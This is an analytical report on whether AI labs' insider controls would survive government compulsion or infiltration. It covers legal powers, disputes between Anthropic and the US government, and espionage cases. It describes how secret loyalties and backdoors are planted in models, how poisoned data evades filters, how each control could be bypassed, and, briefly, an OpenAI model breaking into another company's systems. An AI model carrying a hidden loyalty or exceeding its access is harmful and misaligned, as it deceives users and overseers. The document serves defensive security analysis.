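# Would AI labs' controls against rogue insiders work against a government?

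## What controls do AI labs have against a rogue insider, and what do they assume?

Insider controls are the rules and technical measures an organisation uses to stop its staff from abusing the access their jobs give them. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, need such controls because one employee with the right access could copy a valuable model or secretly change how it behaves. A rogue insider is an employee or executive who misuses legitimate access in this way on their own initiative. A government that wanted to change a model could instead order many employees to cooperate, or recruit several in different teams, and it is unclear how much protection the labs' controls would then provide.

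### How a lab makes a model, and where someone could tamper with it

An AI model of this kind consists of weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. In pre-training, the developer adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well across a huge collection of documents and code, much of it from the public internet. In post-training, the developer uses smaller sets of examples, along with scores for good and bad answers, to teach the model to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or complete long tasks. In deployment, the last stage, the developer loads the finished weights onto servers and opens the model to customers or its own staff.

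Some pre-training data is public, so an outsider can tamper with it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a case from 2025 in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek used those repositories to train its R1 model, and users could afterwards get around the model's safety rules. Such an outsider can't be sure that the planted text will survive the company's filters or have the intended effect.

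An insider has a much better chance, especially in post-training. Most of the data for that stage comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs a person with access, who can study the company's filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet post-training data less strictly than pre-training data. After training, an attacker could still replace the finished weights with a version trained elsewhere. Crude damage to the weights, such as setting many of them to zero, is easier to spot because developers save copies throughout training and would see the model's performance drop.

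### What a secret loyalty is, and why a state might want one

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. That actor, called the principal, could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or anyone else with enough power. A secret loyalty is built in on purpose, unlike bad behaviour that emerges by accident in training. It also differs from a preference that a company writes into its published rules for a model, because customers and journalists can read those rules and object to them.

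In the simplest kind of secret loyalty, a backdoor, the model behaves normally until it encounters a particular phrase or situation, and then does one harmful thing. In the most ambitious kind, the model needs no trigger and looks for ways to serve its principal in whatever task it has. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that backdoors were already feasible, and that models of the time lacked the awareness and agency for the more ambitious kind but might soon acquire them. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already train proof-of-concept secret loyalties into openly available models, and that audits which look only at the model's answers miss them.

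A state might want to corrupt an AI model because one model can affect many systems. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence in 2028, after years of breaking into American software one system at a time. By then a handful of AI coding agents write nearly all new code at the largest American technology companies, so the operatives corrupt one of those agents. The corrupted agent adds subtle flaws only when it recognises an American project, and rarely enough that they pass for ordinary mistakes. The scenario is fictional, but the dependence on AI it describes is growing. The potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. A model loyal to a state could also skew intelligence assessments, or make a drone ignore targets that carry a certain mark.

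A government might want the same thing at home. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* ranks company leaders and state actors as its top concerns, and warns that a small group could use a widely deployed model to gather power and, at the extreme, stage a coup. Banerjee and Aarne point to one deterrent for states, which is the risk of getting caught and facing diplomatic damage and retaliation. That risk restrains a foreign state much more than a host state (the government whose laws the lab and its staff live under), because a host state mainly risks scandal at home.

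### Four controls on one training run

Suppose a lab wants its model to get better at checking contracts. An engineer collects contracts with expert comments, writes a script that scores the model's attempts, and asks to start a post-training run. A lab with a full set of insider controls would check this work at four points.

When the engineer changes the training script, a colleague has to read and accept the change before the lab's systems will use it. This code review is meant to stop an engineer from slipping in, say, a line that gives extra reward to answers favouring one company, or one that loads a file nobody else knows about. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a strict form of code review for repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes need additional reviews, every change carries a cryptographic signature,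 and a named team owns each critical part. Anthropic's own model, Claude, helps review routine changes.

A data provenance log records which data went into a model, where it came from and how it was changed. For the contract run, it would show which supplier delivered the contracts, that a filter removed some of them and that the engineer rewrote others. An engineer who wanted to add a few hundred poisoned examples would have to leave them out of the log, which an auditor could notice, or enter them under a false description. Banerjee and Aarne count such records among the main defences of a model's integrity, and consider all of these defences significantly underdeveloped. Published plans partly support this view. When Anthropic set out its intended security measures in 2024, the requirement for provenance records applied to software packages. The company has set itself the goal of having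 central records of all critical development work by January 2027.

Before the run starts, the engineer needs multi-party sign-off, which means approval from at least one other authorised person. The second person checks that the run has a legitimate purpose and uses the reviewed code and the logged data. This should stop an employee from secretly training a variant of the model and passing it off as the real one. Anthropic's version is again the best documented. An employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time, and the permission expires automatically. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights.

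These rules govern access to the weights, which is narrower than approval of a training run. A post-training run has to load the weights, so the rules may well apply to it. But the approver then judges whether the engineer has a good reason to access the model. Reviewing what the engineer plans to train the model to do requires a separate check.

After the training run, people outside the engineer's team conduct an internal audit. They test the new model and compare the records to check that the approved code ran on the logged data. The audit is the last chance to catch whatever got past the earlier controls, and knowing it will happen should deter people from trying. Anthropic's audit includes regular reviews of its own compliance and, about once a year, an outside review of its procedures, both under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company also tests models for behaviour that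 departs from the published principles it trains them on. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

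Anthropic also tried something close to a content audit of post-training, checking a representative sample of its data and rewards for serious conflicts with the model's published principles. In October 2026, the company said it no longer ran the check routinely because it had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Stopping was a sensible use of staff time if the worry is honest error, but the result is weak evidence about sabotage. The check looked for conflicts that Claude itself could detect, and an insider who knew this would write examples that Claude would not flag.

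### What the four controls take for granted

Each of these controls relies on a second person to check the engineer. The reviewer has to object to suspicious code, the keeper of the log has to leave it unaltered, the approver has to be willing to refuse, and the auditor has to report what the tests show. The controls therefore rest on the assumption that only a few people are dishonest and that those few are not the people whose approval the attacker needs. Anthropic, for example, says its two-person rule makes "a compromise of any one user account" less likely to expose the weights.

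The controls also depend on the honest majority being free to speak up. Anthropic, for example, lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, offers more than one recipient in case the report concerns a senior person, promises protection from retaliation, and does not use non-disparagement clauses to keep people from raising safety concerns in public. These promises can protect employees from their employer but not from a prosecutor or a security service.

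Both points rest on the idea that if one safeguard fails, others help to prevent harm, which is how OpenAI explains its use of several layers. OpenAI is writing about models that misbehave, but the same reasoning applies to people, and it is sound as long as the layers fail for separate reasons. When one event or actor disables several safeguards at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A government could cause one through compulsion, which means using legal orders, threats or pressure to make people or companies act. It could also use infiltration, which means placing its agents in the organisation or recruiting people who already work there.

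The assumption is doubtful even when no government is involved. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews meant to check them. A government with one such executive's cooperation would gain those powers.

### Which attackers the labs plan for

Anthropic has been the most explicit about which attackers its controls don't cover. Its policy long used AI Safety Levels (ASL), sets of safeguards that grow stricter as models become more capable. In May 2025 it activated the third level, ASL-3, for its model Claude Opus 4. The security half of that standard added more than 100 controls, and 5.2% of the company's employees worked on security or related tasks at the time. Anthropic intended the standard to protect against politically motivated hackers, organised crime, terrorist groups, corporate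 spies, "basic insiders" and state-backed groups that attack broadly without choosing specific targets. It excluded nation-state attackers, "sophisticated insiders" and state-compromised insiders, who have legitimate access but act for a government by choice, for pay or under pressure.

Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill. A sophisticated insider has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request it for a limited time, while a basic insider has no access. The engineer in the contract example, who must load the weights to train the model, would very probably count as sophisticated. So the standard left out most of the people in a position to build in a secret loyalty, whoever they work for.

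Anthropic had widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025 by amending a footnote. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The excluded insiders still faced controls, but Anthropic did not claim that these would stop them. The two-person rule applies to people who can access the weights, and Anthropic said in its announcement that it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insider threats.

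A common yardstick for security against states comes from the American research organisation RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights. RAND graded security by the strength of the attacker it should withstand. The highest grade, SL5, is for top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. That advice is useful to a lab that fears a foreign state, but a lab that fears its own government would be seeking help from the potential attacker.

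Anthropic (2026) quoted this judgement in February, when it announced the third version of its policy and explained why it was giving up some of the old structure. The company had managed ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, but it now thought the protections it had sketched for higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It separated what it will do regardless of others from what it believes the whole industry should do.

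Measures against insiders and states fall mostly on the industry's side of that division. In the version of July 2026, Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research on a large scale, developers should make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. The case has to cover unauthorised changes to models, and the restrictions should bind everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic thinks automation on this scale could arrive as soon as early 2027. It also recommends security at about RAND's SL4, one level below the top. It says it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally. The required strength depends on the strongest attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. A government that enforced such a regime would presumably not count as one of those attackers.

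In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI says it thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow, but adds that the new reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that it could isolate its networks from the outside world within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run finished models in isolated environments in the near future. Anthropic had given physical security less attention in that project.

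OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework on 28 May to explain how it complies with Californian and European rules. The framework covers four kinds of severe risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Its security chapter promises to protect both training data and weights from unauthorised access and compromise, which at least touches on tampering. The company's older Preparedness Framework has a security appendix that consists mostly of general principles, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* on the blog AI Lab Watch. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The changes that OpenAI described in November deal mainly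 with the danger of a model escaping its test environment. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind adopted a framework broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of the first version in 2023.

### Theft and tampering

Most of these standards grew out of concern about theft. Anthropic wrote ASL-3 to protect against "most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and RAND's report was also about weights. Information security treats theft as a breach of confidentiality and tampering as a breach of integrity. A thief gets a copy of the model and can run it without the company's safeguards, but the original is unchanged. Successful tampering alters the original, which the company then delivers to every customer.

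A control that works well against theft can be useless against tampering. Anthropic's most distinctive measure limits how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are stored. The weights are so large that stealing them would take a long time, and the unusual traffic would raise an alarm. The limit doesn't stop someone from planting a loyalty in the model, because they only need to add a modest number of training examples, which enter by the same route as all the others.

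The difference between theft and tampering also weakens Anthropic's reason for excluding targeted state operations from ASL-3. Anthropic expected further tests to confirm that the model would not add much to a state's ability to do harm. This is a reasonable argument about theft, since a government with its own weapons laboratories gains little from stealing a chatbot that knows some biology. But a government that tampers with a model benefits when other people keep using it, and that benefit grows with the number of ministries, banks and software companies that rely on the model, however little the model knows about weapons.

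Banerjee and Aarne found no framework for integrity that, like RAND's report, maps the threats and defines levels of protection. In 2026 Anthropic began to address this gap in its own plans. Its public roadmap now defines security as preventing theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models, and the central records planned for January 2027 should help to show whether insiders, attackers or AI models have interfered with training. The roadmap's targets are public goals rather than hard commitments. In *Previous goals*, an archive of older targets, Anthropic considers that very sophisticated attackers might one day alter its models for their own ends. It has since built a prototype for inference verification, a method of checking that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights.

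## What can a government order a lab and its staff to do?

Most of the laws that let a government compel a technology company were written for wiretaps, criminal evidence or wartime production. How far they apply to an AI lab depends on how officials and courts interpret general words such as "assistance" and "capability". For a secret loyalty, the most important questions are whether an order can make a company change its product rather than hand over data, and whether the staff who carry out the order are allowed to talk about it.

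### The main legal powers

| Power | Who can receive an order | Individual employees? | Changes to a product? | Secrecy | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: All Writs Act | Anyone whose help a court needs to carry out another order, such as a search warrant | Yes, in principle | Courts disagree | None in the Act, but a judge can seal the case | Objection to the judge, then appeal |
| US: Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, section 702 | Communications providers, broadly defined | Yes, the definition covers them | Only as "assistance" with surveillance | The provider must keep the surveillance secret | Petition to a court that sits in secret |
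| US: national security letters | Phone and internet companies; related laws cover banks and credit agencies | The letter goes to the company, but the gag binds its staff | No, records only | The FBI can impose a gag | Federal court |
| US: Defense Production Act | Any person or company able to supply what national defence needs | Not through employment contracts | Unclear | No general gag | Federal court |
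| US: export controls | Anyone who exports controlled goods, software or technology | Yes | Not directly, as they restrict access | No general gag | Narrow, because Congress excluded most ordinary court review |
| UK: technical capability notices | Telecoms and postal operators, including foreign ones | No, unless the person is the operator | Yes | Company and staff need a minister's permission to reveal the notice | Ministerial review, then a special tribunal |
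| Australia: Assistance and Access Act 2018 | Communications providers, including makers of software used in Australia | The government says no, apart from people who trade alone | Yes | Up to five years in prison for disclosure | Expert assessment of some notices, then the courts |
| China: National Intelligence Law, articles 7 and 14 | All organisations and citizens | Yes | The text sets no limit | A duty to keep intelligence work secret | Complaint to the authorities |

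The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". In 1977 the Supreme Court relied on it to make a telephone company help the FBI install a device that recorded dialled numbers. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how heavy the burden on it would be and whether investigators could manage without its help. Because an order under the Act must support another court proceeding, a judge couldn't use the Act on its own to order a lab to retrain a model.

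Surveillance under Section 702 needs no individual warrant. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence can direct a provider to give all the help necessary to collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States, and a court approves the programme's general rules, usually once a year. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to include most service businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The definition also covers the provider's officers, employees, custodians and agents. A lab that runs a chatbot for the public would probably count as a provider. The 2024 renewal ran until April 2026, but under the law's transition rules, a directive tied to an approved certification can stay in force after the section expires.

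National security letters give the FBI much less, mainly subscribers' names, addresses and calling records. Their gag rule is more relevant to a lab. If a senior FBI official certifies that disclosure could cause harm, for example to national security or to an investigation, the company and its employees may not reveal the letter. The recipient may still tell a lawyer and the people whose help it needs to comply, and it can make the government defend the gag before a judge. A similar rule for training runs would let the engineer carrying out an order know about it but prohibit telling the auditor.

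Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make a company accept contracts for national defence and put them ahead of other work. The Act excludes contracts of employment, so the government can't use it to draft an engineer. Commerce Department regulations normally let a supplier turn down an order for an item it does not supply. A lab could argue that a model with altered behaviour is such an item, but the department can direct it to accept the order anyway. The Act also shields companies from damages for complying with an order, which removes one reason to resist.

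Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is much more explicit about product changes. The Home Secretary can issue a technical capability notice that requires an operator to build and maintain the means to carry out future warrants. The notice can also require the operator to remove encryption it has applied itself. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a senior judge, must approve the notice as necessary and proportionate. Since 2024, an operator that asks for a review of a notice may not make changes during the review that would reduce the authorities' existing access.

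Australian authorities can ask a provider to help voluntarily, order it to use abilities it already has, or order it to build new ones. The help can include installing software, modifying a service and concealing that a covert act took place. The duty to conceal does not extend to false statements or dishonest conduct, so an engineer might have to keep quiet about a change but would not have to lie to an auditor who asked directly. When authorities propose an order to build something new, the provider can ask for a technical expert and a retired senior judge to assess it.

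Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law". Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request this help. A person who obstructs the work risks prosecution or up to 15 days' detention. Lawyers acting for the telecoms company Huawei argued that Chinese law gives the state no power to order hidden access to equipment, and the words "in accordance with law" give that argument some support. But China has no independent court where a company could test that reading against the security services.

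### Apple and the FBI, 2016

In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI open the work iPhone of Syed Rizwan Farook, who with his wife had killed 14 people in San Bernardino two months before. The phone would erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. The FBI wanted Apple to write a version of its operating system without that protection, and without the delays between guesses, so that a computer could try every code. An iPhone accepts only system software that carries Apple's cryptographic signature, so the FBI couldn't use a version it wrote itself.

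Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that the All Writs Act did not authorize such an order, and that forcing its engineers to write code would violate the company's freedom of speech. The Justice Department replied that the software would work on only one phone and that Apple could keep it on its own premises. In a New York drug case that same month, another magistrate judge refused a similar request, reasoning that Congress had considered granting such a power and had not done so.

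The California case ended without a final ruling because the FBI found another way into the phone in March and withdrew its request. No appeal court has decided whether the Act can make a company write and sign new software to defeat its own product's security. The government did ask for such an order, however, and one judge granted it before hearing from Apple. The dispute was also unusually public. Apple published a letter to its customers the day the judge issued the order, which it could not have done under a gag.

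### Apple and the British notice

In January 2025 the Home Office reportedly used a technical capability notice to order Apple to provide access to files that customers worldwide had protected with Advanced Data Protection. This optional feature encrypts cloud storage so that even Apple can't read it. The public learned of the notice through press reports in February, because Apple was not allowed to confirm that it existed.

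Later that month Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain rather than build a way around it, and went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but in April 2025 the tribunal refused and published the basic details. The American government also objected to the notice, and in August the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the notice. But by October newspapers had reported a second notice, issued in September and limited to British users' data. The Home Office would neither confirm nor deny it.

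Apple's customers could tell that something had happened because a feature disappeared. A lab ordered to add a hidden loyalty to its model would have no feature to withdraw. The model would look the same as before if the lab obeyed. A lab that refused might have to stop offering the model in that country without explaining why.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026

The US government used two different powers against Anthropic in 2026. The first dispute began when the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company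 until 27 February to drop those two as well. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions.

After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March. Anthropic challenged it in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

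The government justified the designation partly as a defence against tampering. A Pentagon memorandum warned that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors", and one of the laws defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage a national security system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it. A secret loyalty that a hostile power built into a model would fit that definition. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the department had no evidence that Anthropic planned such tampering. Anthropic could not reach or alter a model once the department had it, and the department and its cloud suppliers tested each new model before use. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and found the designation baseless.

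A month later, the Washington appeals court reached the opposite result under the other law, by two votes to one. It held that a company's conduct can make it a supply chain risk even without a bad motive, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, objected that honest and open restrictions are not the kind of risk Congress meant.

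The dispute is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The Californian judgment remains in force, but it does not oblige the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. A government lawyer had said the department would finish removing Claude by 30 September (Outlook Business, *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*).

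Anthropic kept its two restrictions throughout, so the pressure failed in its immediate aim. The company could also explain its position to the public and the courts because the demand concerned written contract terms. If the government made a classified request about the model itself, the company might not be able to refuse or to explain its position in the same way.

### The June order on foreign nationals

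At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control directive covering its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals from accessing the models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The government cited national security but gave no specifics in its letter. Anthropic disagreed with the decision but complied the same day. It shut off both models for all customers because, as Tech Policy Press noted, it couldn't reliably screen users by nationality.

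The Commerce Department has used a provision that lets it tell a single company, by private letter, that it needs an export licence. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether an AI company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. This is hard to test because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A person who deliberately breaks the controls can face up to 20 years in prison.

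*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report, says the order followed a warning from Amazon, which had found what the government considered a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and thought the flaws it exposed were minor. In late June the department let some approved organisations use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that global access to Fable was back on 1 July.

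The government got commitments from Anthropic in return for lifting the ban. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols and releases for current and future models (Outlook Business, *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*). Cooperation on releases could make the models safer. It also gives officials regular contact with the people who decide what to release, and Anthropic has a strong reason to stay on good terms with those officials after losing its best products for more than two weeks.

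The order bears on insider controls through its effect on staff, though it did not change what the models had learned, and nothing suggests that the government wanted it to. Multi-party sign-off works only if the second person has access to what they are approving. With one letter, the government took that access away from every foreign employee, and it could presumably do so again during a particular training run. The employees who kept access would all be people over whom the government has the most legal power.

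### Pressure without an order

Much of a government's influence over a lab does not depend on a statute. In June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. OpenAI complied but objected to the practice as a long-term arrangement. An informal request like this gives the company no order to challenge in court and leaves outsiders with less of a record.

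A government can use contracts to pressure a lab into agreeing to a request. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, and the attempt to cut the company off from every military contractor threatened far more than that. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported that 17 former officials told the appeals court in October that its ruling would let any administration punish a company that had fallen out of favour. They worried about companies publicly abandoning safeguards, but the same threat could also persuade a company to accept a change in private.

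A government can put pressure on individual employees through their security clearances. Anthropic went through an 18-month vetting process before it could support classified projects, and employees on such projects need their own clearances. American courts rarely question a decision to withdraw one. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the suspension of clearances at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne because it employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had disputed Trump's claims about the 2020 election. Krebs resigned a week later. An approver who expected similar treatment would hesitate to refuse a government's request.

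Visas give a government similar leverage over foreign staff, who may lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs. Officials can also use visas to put pressure on the employer. A presidential proclamation of September 2025 imposed a $100,000 payment on many new skilled-worker visas and let the Homeland Security Secretary exempt individual companies, a favour that could be offered to any lab that recruits abroad.

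### Host states and foreign states

A host state can combine all these methods. It can send an order to the company, forbid the staff to discuss it, prosecute those who do, and protect those who comply from lawsuits. It can also approach the chief executive, the security team and the auditors on the same day, and each may believe the law requires them to obey. An employee who doubts the order can report it only to other parts of the same government.

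A foreign state lacks most of this power. China can demand help from its citizens anywhere under Article 7, but it can't send police to an office in San Francisco. An employee who secretly acts on its instructions there probably commits a crime under American law, and one who reports the approach can expect help from the FBI. The foreign state also has to approach people individually, and each approach could expose the operation.

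A government's strongest hold on an employee who has moved abroad is usually what they left behind, such as parents, property or the ability to go home safely. In 2017, people working for the Chinese government flew an elderly man to New Jersey to press his son, a former official, to return to China. In 2023, a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over the campaign. The son was not an engineer, and China considered him a fugitive, but the same method could be used on anyone with family within the state's reach. Screening staff for political loyalty would miss this risk because the pressure doesn't depend on the employee's sympathies.

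Some companies are subject to more than one government. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and its parent company in California, so Britain and the United States can both compel it and many of its staff. The British notice to Apple shows that a state can also make demands of a foreign company that only has customers there. The company can avoid these demands by leaving that market, but its local employees can't avoid them as easily.

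### Could a state order a secret loyalty?

No state is publicly known to have ordered a developer to build a hidden allegiance into an AI model. Such an order could remain secret, though, because several of these laws forbid the recipient to reveal one. In 2015, for example, Yahoo secretly built software to scan its customers' incoming email for the US government, and the public learned of it only a year later. China does require chatbots to reflect "core socialist values", but it published that rule, so the resulting bias is not a secret loyalty.

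In the democracies, surveillance laws are the ones officials could interpret most broadly to compel a lab's help. Suppose an agency wanted a model to recognise certain foreign users and secretly copy their conversations to the government. Officials could describe that as assistance under section 702, or as a capability to carry out warrants under the British Act. The model would be serving an undisclosed principal, though only narrowly. British warrants can also authorise interference with equipment, so a notice could conceivably require a coding model to help put spyware on a suspect's computer.

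A government would find it much harder to justify ordering a broader loyalty. No power in the American, British or Australian laws plainly lets a government make a model skew its advice to a rival's officials, favour the ruling party or weaken the code it writes for every customer. The US government could perhaps use the Defense Production Act to order a special model for the military, but it would have to stretch the Act considerably to alter the civilian model in secret. Australia bans notices that would create a "systemic weakness", but the ban protects encryption and similar security features, and it isn't clear that a model's honesty is one of them. China's law contains no comparable list of purposes or methods, and an agency could describe almost any loyalty as "assistance".

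A head of state may not need secrecy. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a president who openly demands that government AI systems put presidential orders first, and argues that this might succeed despite resignations and media protest. It also names government officials and foreign adversaries as possible sources of secret loyalties, though it considers the leaders of AI companies a greater risk. A government that can openly make its own systems obey it would mainly want hidden loyalty in models used by others, such as its opponents, its courts or foreign customers.

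Legal limits also protect a lab only if somebody enforces them in time. The June order stayed in force for 18 days on an untested reading of export law, and a lab can complete some post-training runs in less time. In both Apple cases and in the Pentagon dispute, the company itself went to court. If a lab's leaders agreed with the government, or feared it too much to sue, customers of the altered model could not challenge the order because they would not know about it.

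## How do states get several agents into one organisation?

A foreign state that can't order a lab's staff to cooperate can still try to infiltrate the lab. Most publicly known spy cases involve one agent in an organisation. In the few that involve several, whether the agents knew about each other greatly affected how well they could work together and how much investigators could learn by arresting one of them.

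### Soviet sources in the Manhattan Project

Three people passed information to the Soviet Union from separate parts of Los Alamos, the main design laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, worked in the theoretical division. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who arrived at 18, worked on experiments with implosion, the technique of squeezing plutonium until it explodes. David Greenglass, an army machinist, made parts for the implosion work in a workshop.

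Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass each became spies in a different way. Fuchs had started in Britain in 1941 and continued until 1949. Hall volunteered during a trip to New York in October 1944, and Greenglass's brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited Greenglass a few weeks later. As far as historians know, none of the three knew about the others. This protected them and let Soviet intelligence check one source's reports against another's.

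The arrangement failed for two of the agents because they shared a courier. In June 1945 Harry Gold collected papers from Fuchs in Santa Fe and, the next day, from Greenglass in Albuquerque. American codebreakers identified Fuchs from Soviet cables in 1949. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, the FBI traced Gold by May, and Gold led it to Greenglass in June. Hall had used other couriers. The cables pointed to him too, but the FBI got no confession and he never faced charges. The public learned about him only in the 1990s. In 2019 the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified a fourth Soviet source at Los Alamos, the army engineer Oscar Seborer, who had died four years earlier.

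### Saudi Arabia and Twitter

Saudi officials recruited two people in different jobs at Twitter between November 2014 and May 2015, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*, which announced the case in 2019. The officials wanted the email addresses, phone numbers and other private details of users who had criticised the Saudi government. Ahmad Abouammo managed media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa, and his job gave him access to a tool for retrieving such data (Collins, 2026). Ali Alzabarah was an engineer. Prosecutors say a third man, Ahmed Almutairi, arranged meetings and carried messages for both employees. They do not say in the announcement whether either knew what the other was doing.

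The New York Times reported that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter about Alzabarah in late 2015. Managers confronted him, and he left the country the next day, resigning by email on the way. The FBI questioned Abouammo in 2018 and arrested him a year later.

A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and the judge sentenced him to more than three years. An appeals court upheld the conviction but told the judge to reconsider the sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case* (2025). In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had brought one charge, over a false invoice that Abouammo gave the FBI, in the wrong place (Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026)). The ruling left his conviction for acting as a Saudi agent in place. Alzabarah and Almutairi have not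 stood trial. When the Justice Department announced the charges, it believed both were in Saudi Arabia.

Some governments may be able to force a company to take in their agents instead of recruiting its staff. In 2022 Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, alleged that India's government had forced the company to put a government agent on its payroll. Twitter said Zatko's wider complaint was full of inaccuracies. In 2015 China's police ministry announced that it would set up offices inside major internet companies.

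### North Korean remote workers

North Korea gets people into foreign companies through ordinary hiring. Its IT workers, often based in China or Russia, apply for remote jobs under stolen or borrowed identities. A paid helper in the United States receives the company's laptop and keeps it running at home, so the new employee appears to be in the country. Experts reporting to the UN Security Council estimated in 2024 that North Korea had about 4,000 such workers and earned $250 million to $600 million a year from them.

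American prosecutions give some idea of how many companies have hired North Korean IT workers. In July 2025 a judge sentenced Christina Chapman, an American who had hosted laptops for the workers, to eight and a half years in prison for a scheme that deceived 309 American companies. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced five more guilty pleas in schemes that affected over 136 companies.

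Most of these workers seem to want wages, and most cases don't show several of them acting together inside one firm. One exception is an indictment the department announced in June 2025, which describes a team of North Koreans who worked side by side in the United Arab Emirates. One of them, Jong Pong Ju, got a job at a Serbian company that issued digital tokens. On his recommendation, the company hired a second member of the team under another false name. In February 2022, nine months after getting the job, Jong allegedly stole about $175,000 from the company. The next month, a third member allegedly took about $740,000 from an American company by changing the source code of programs that controlled its money.

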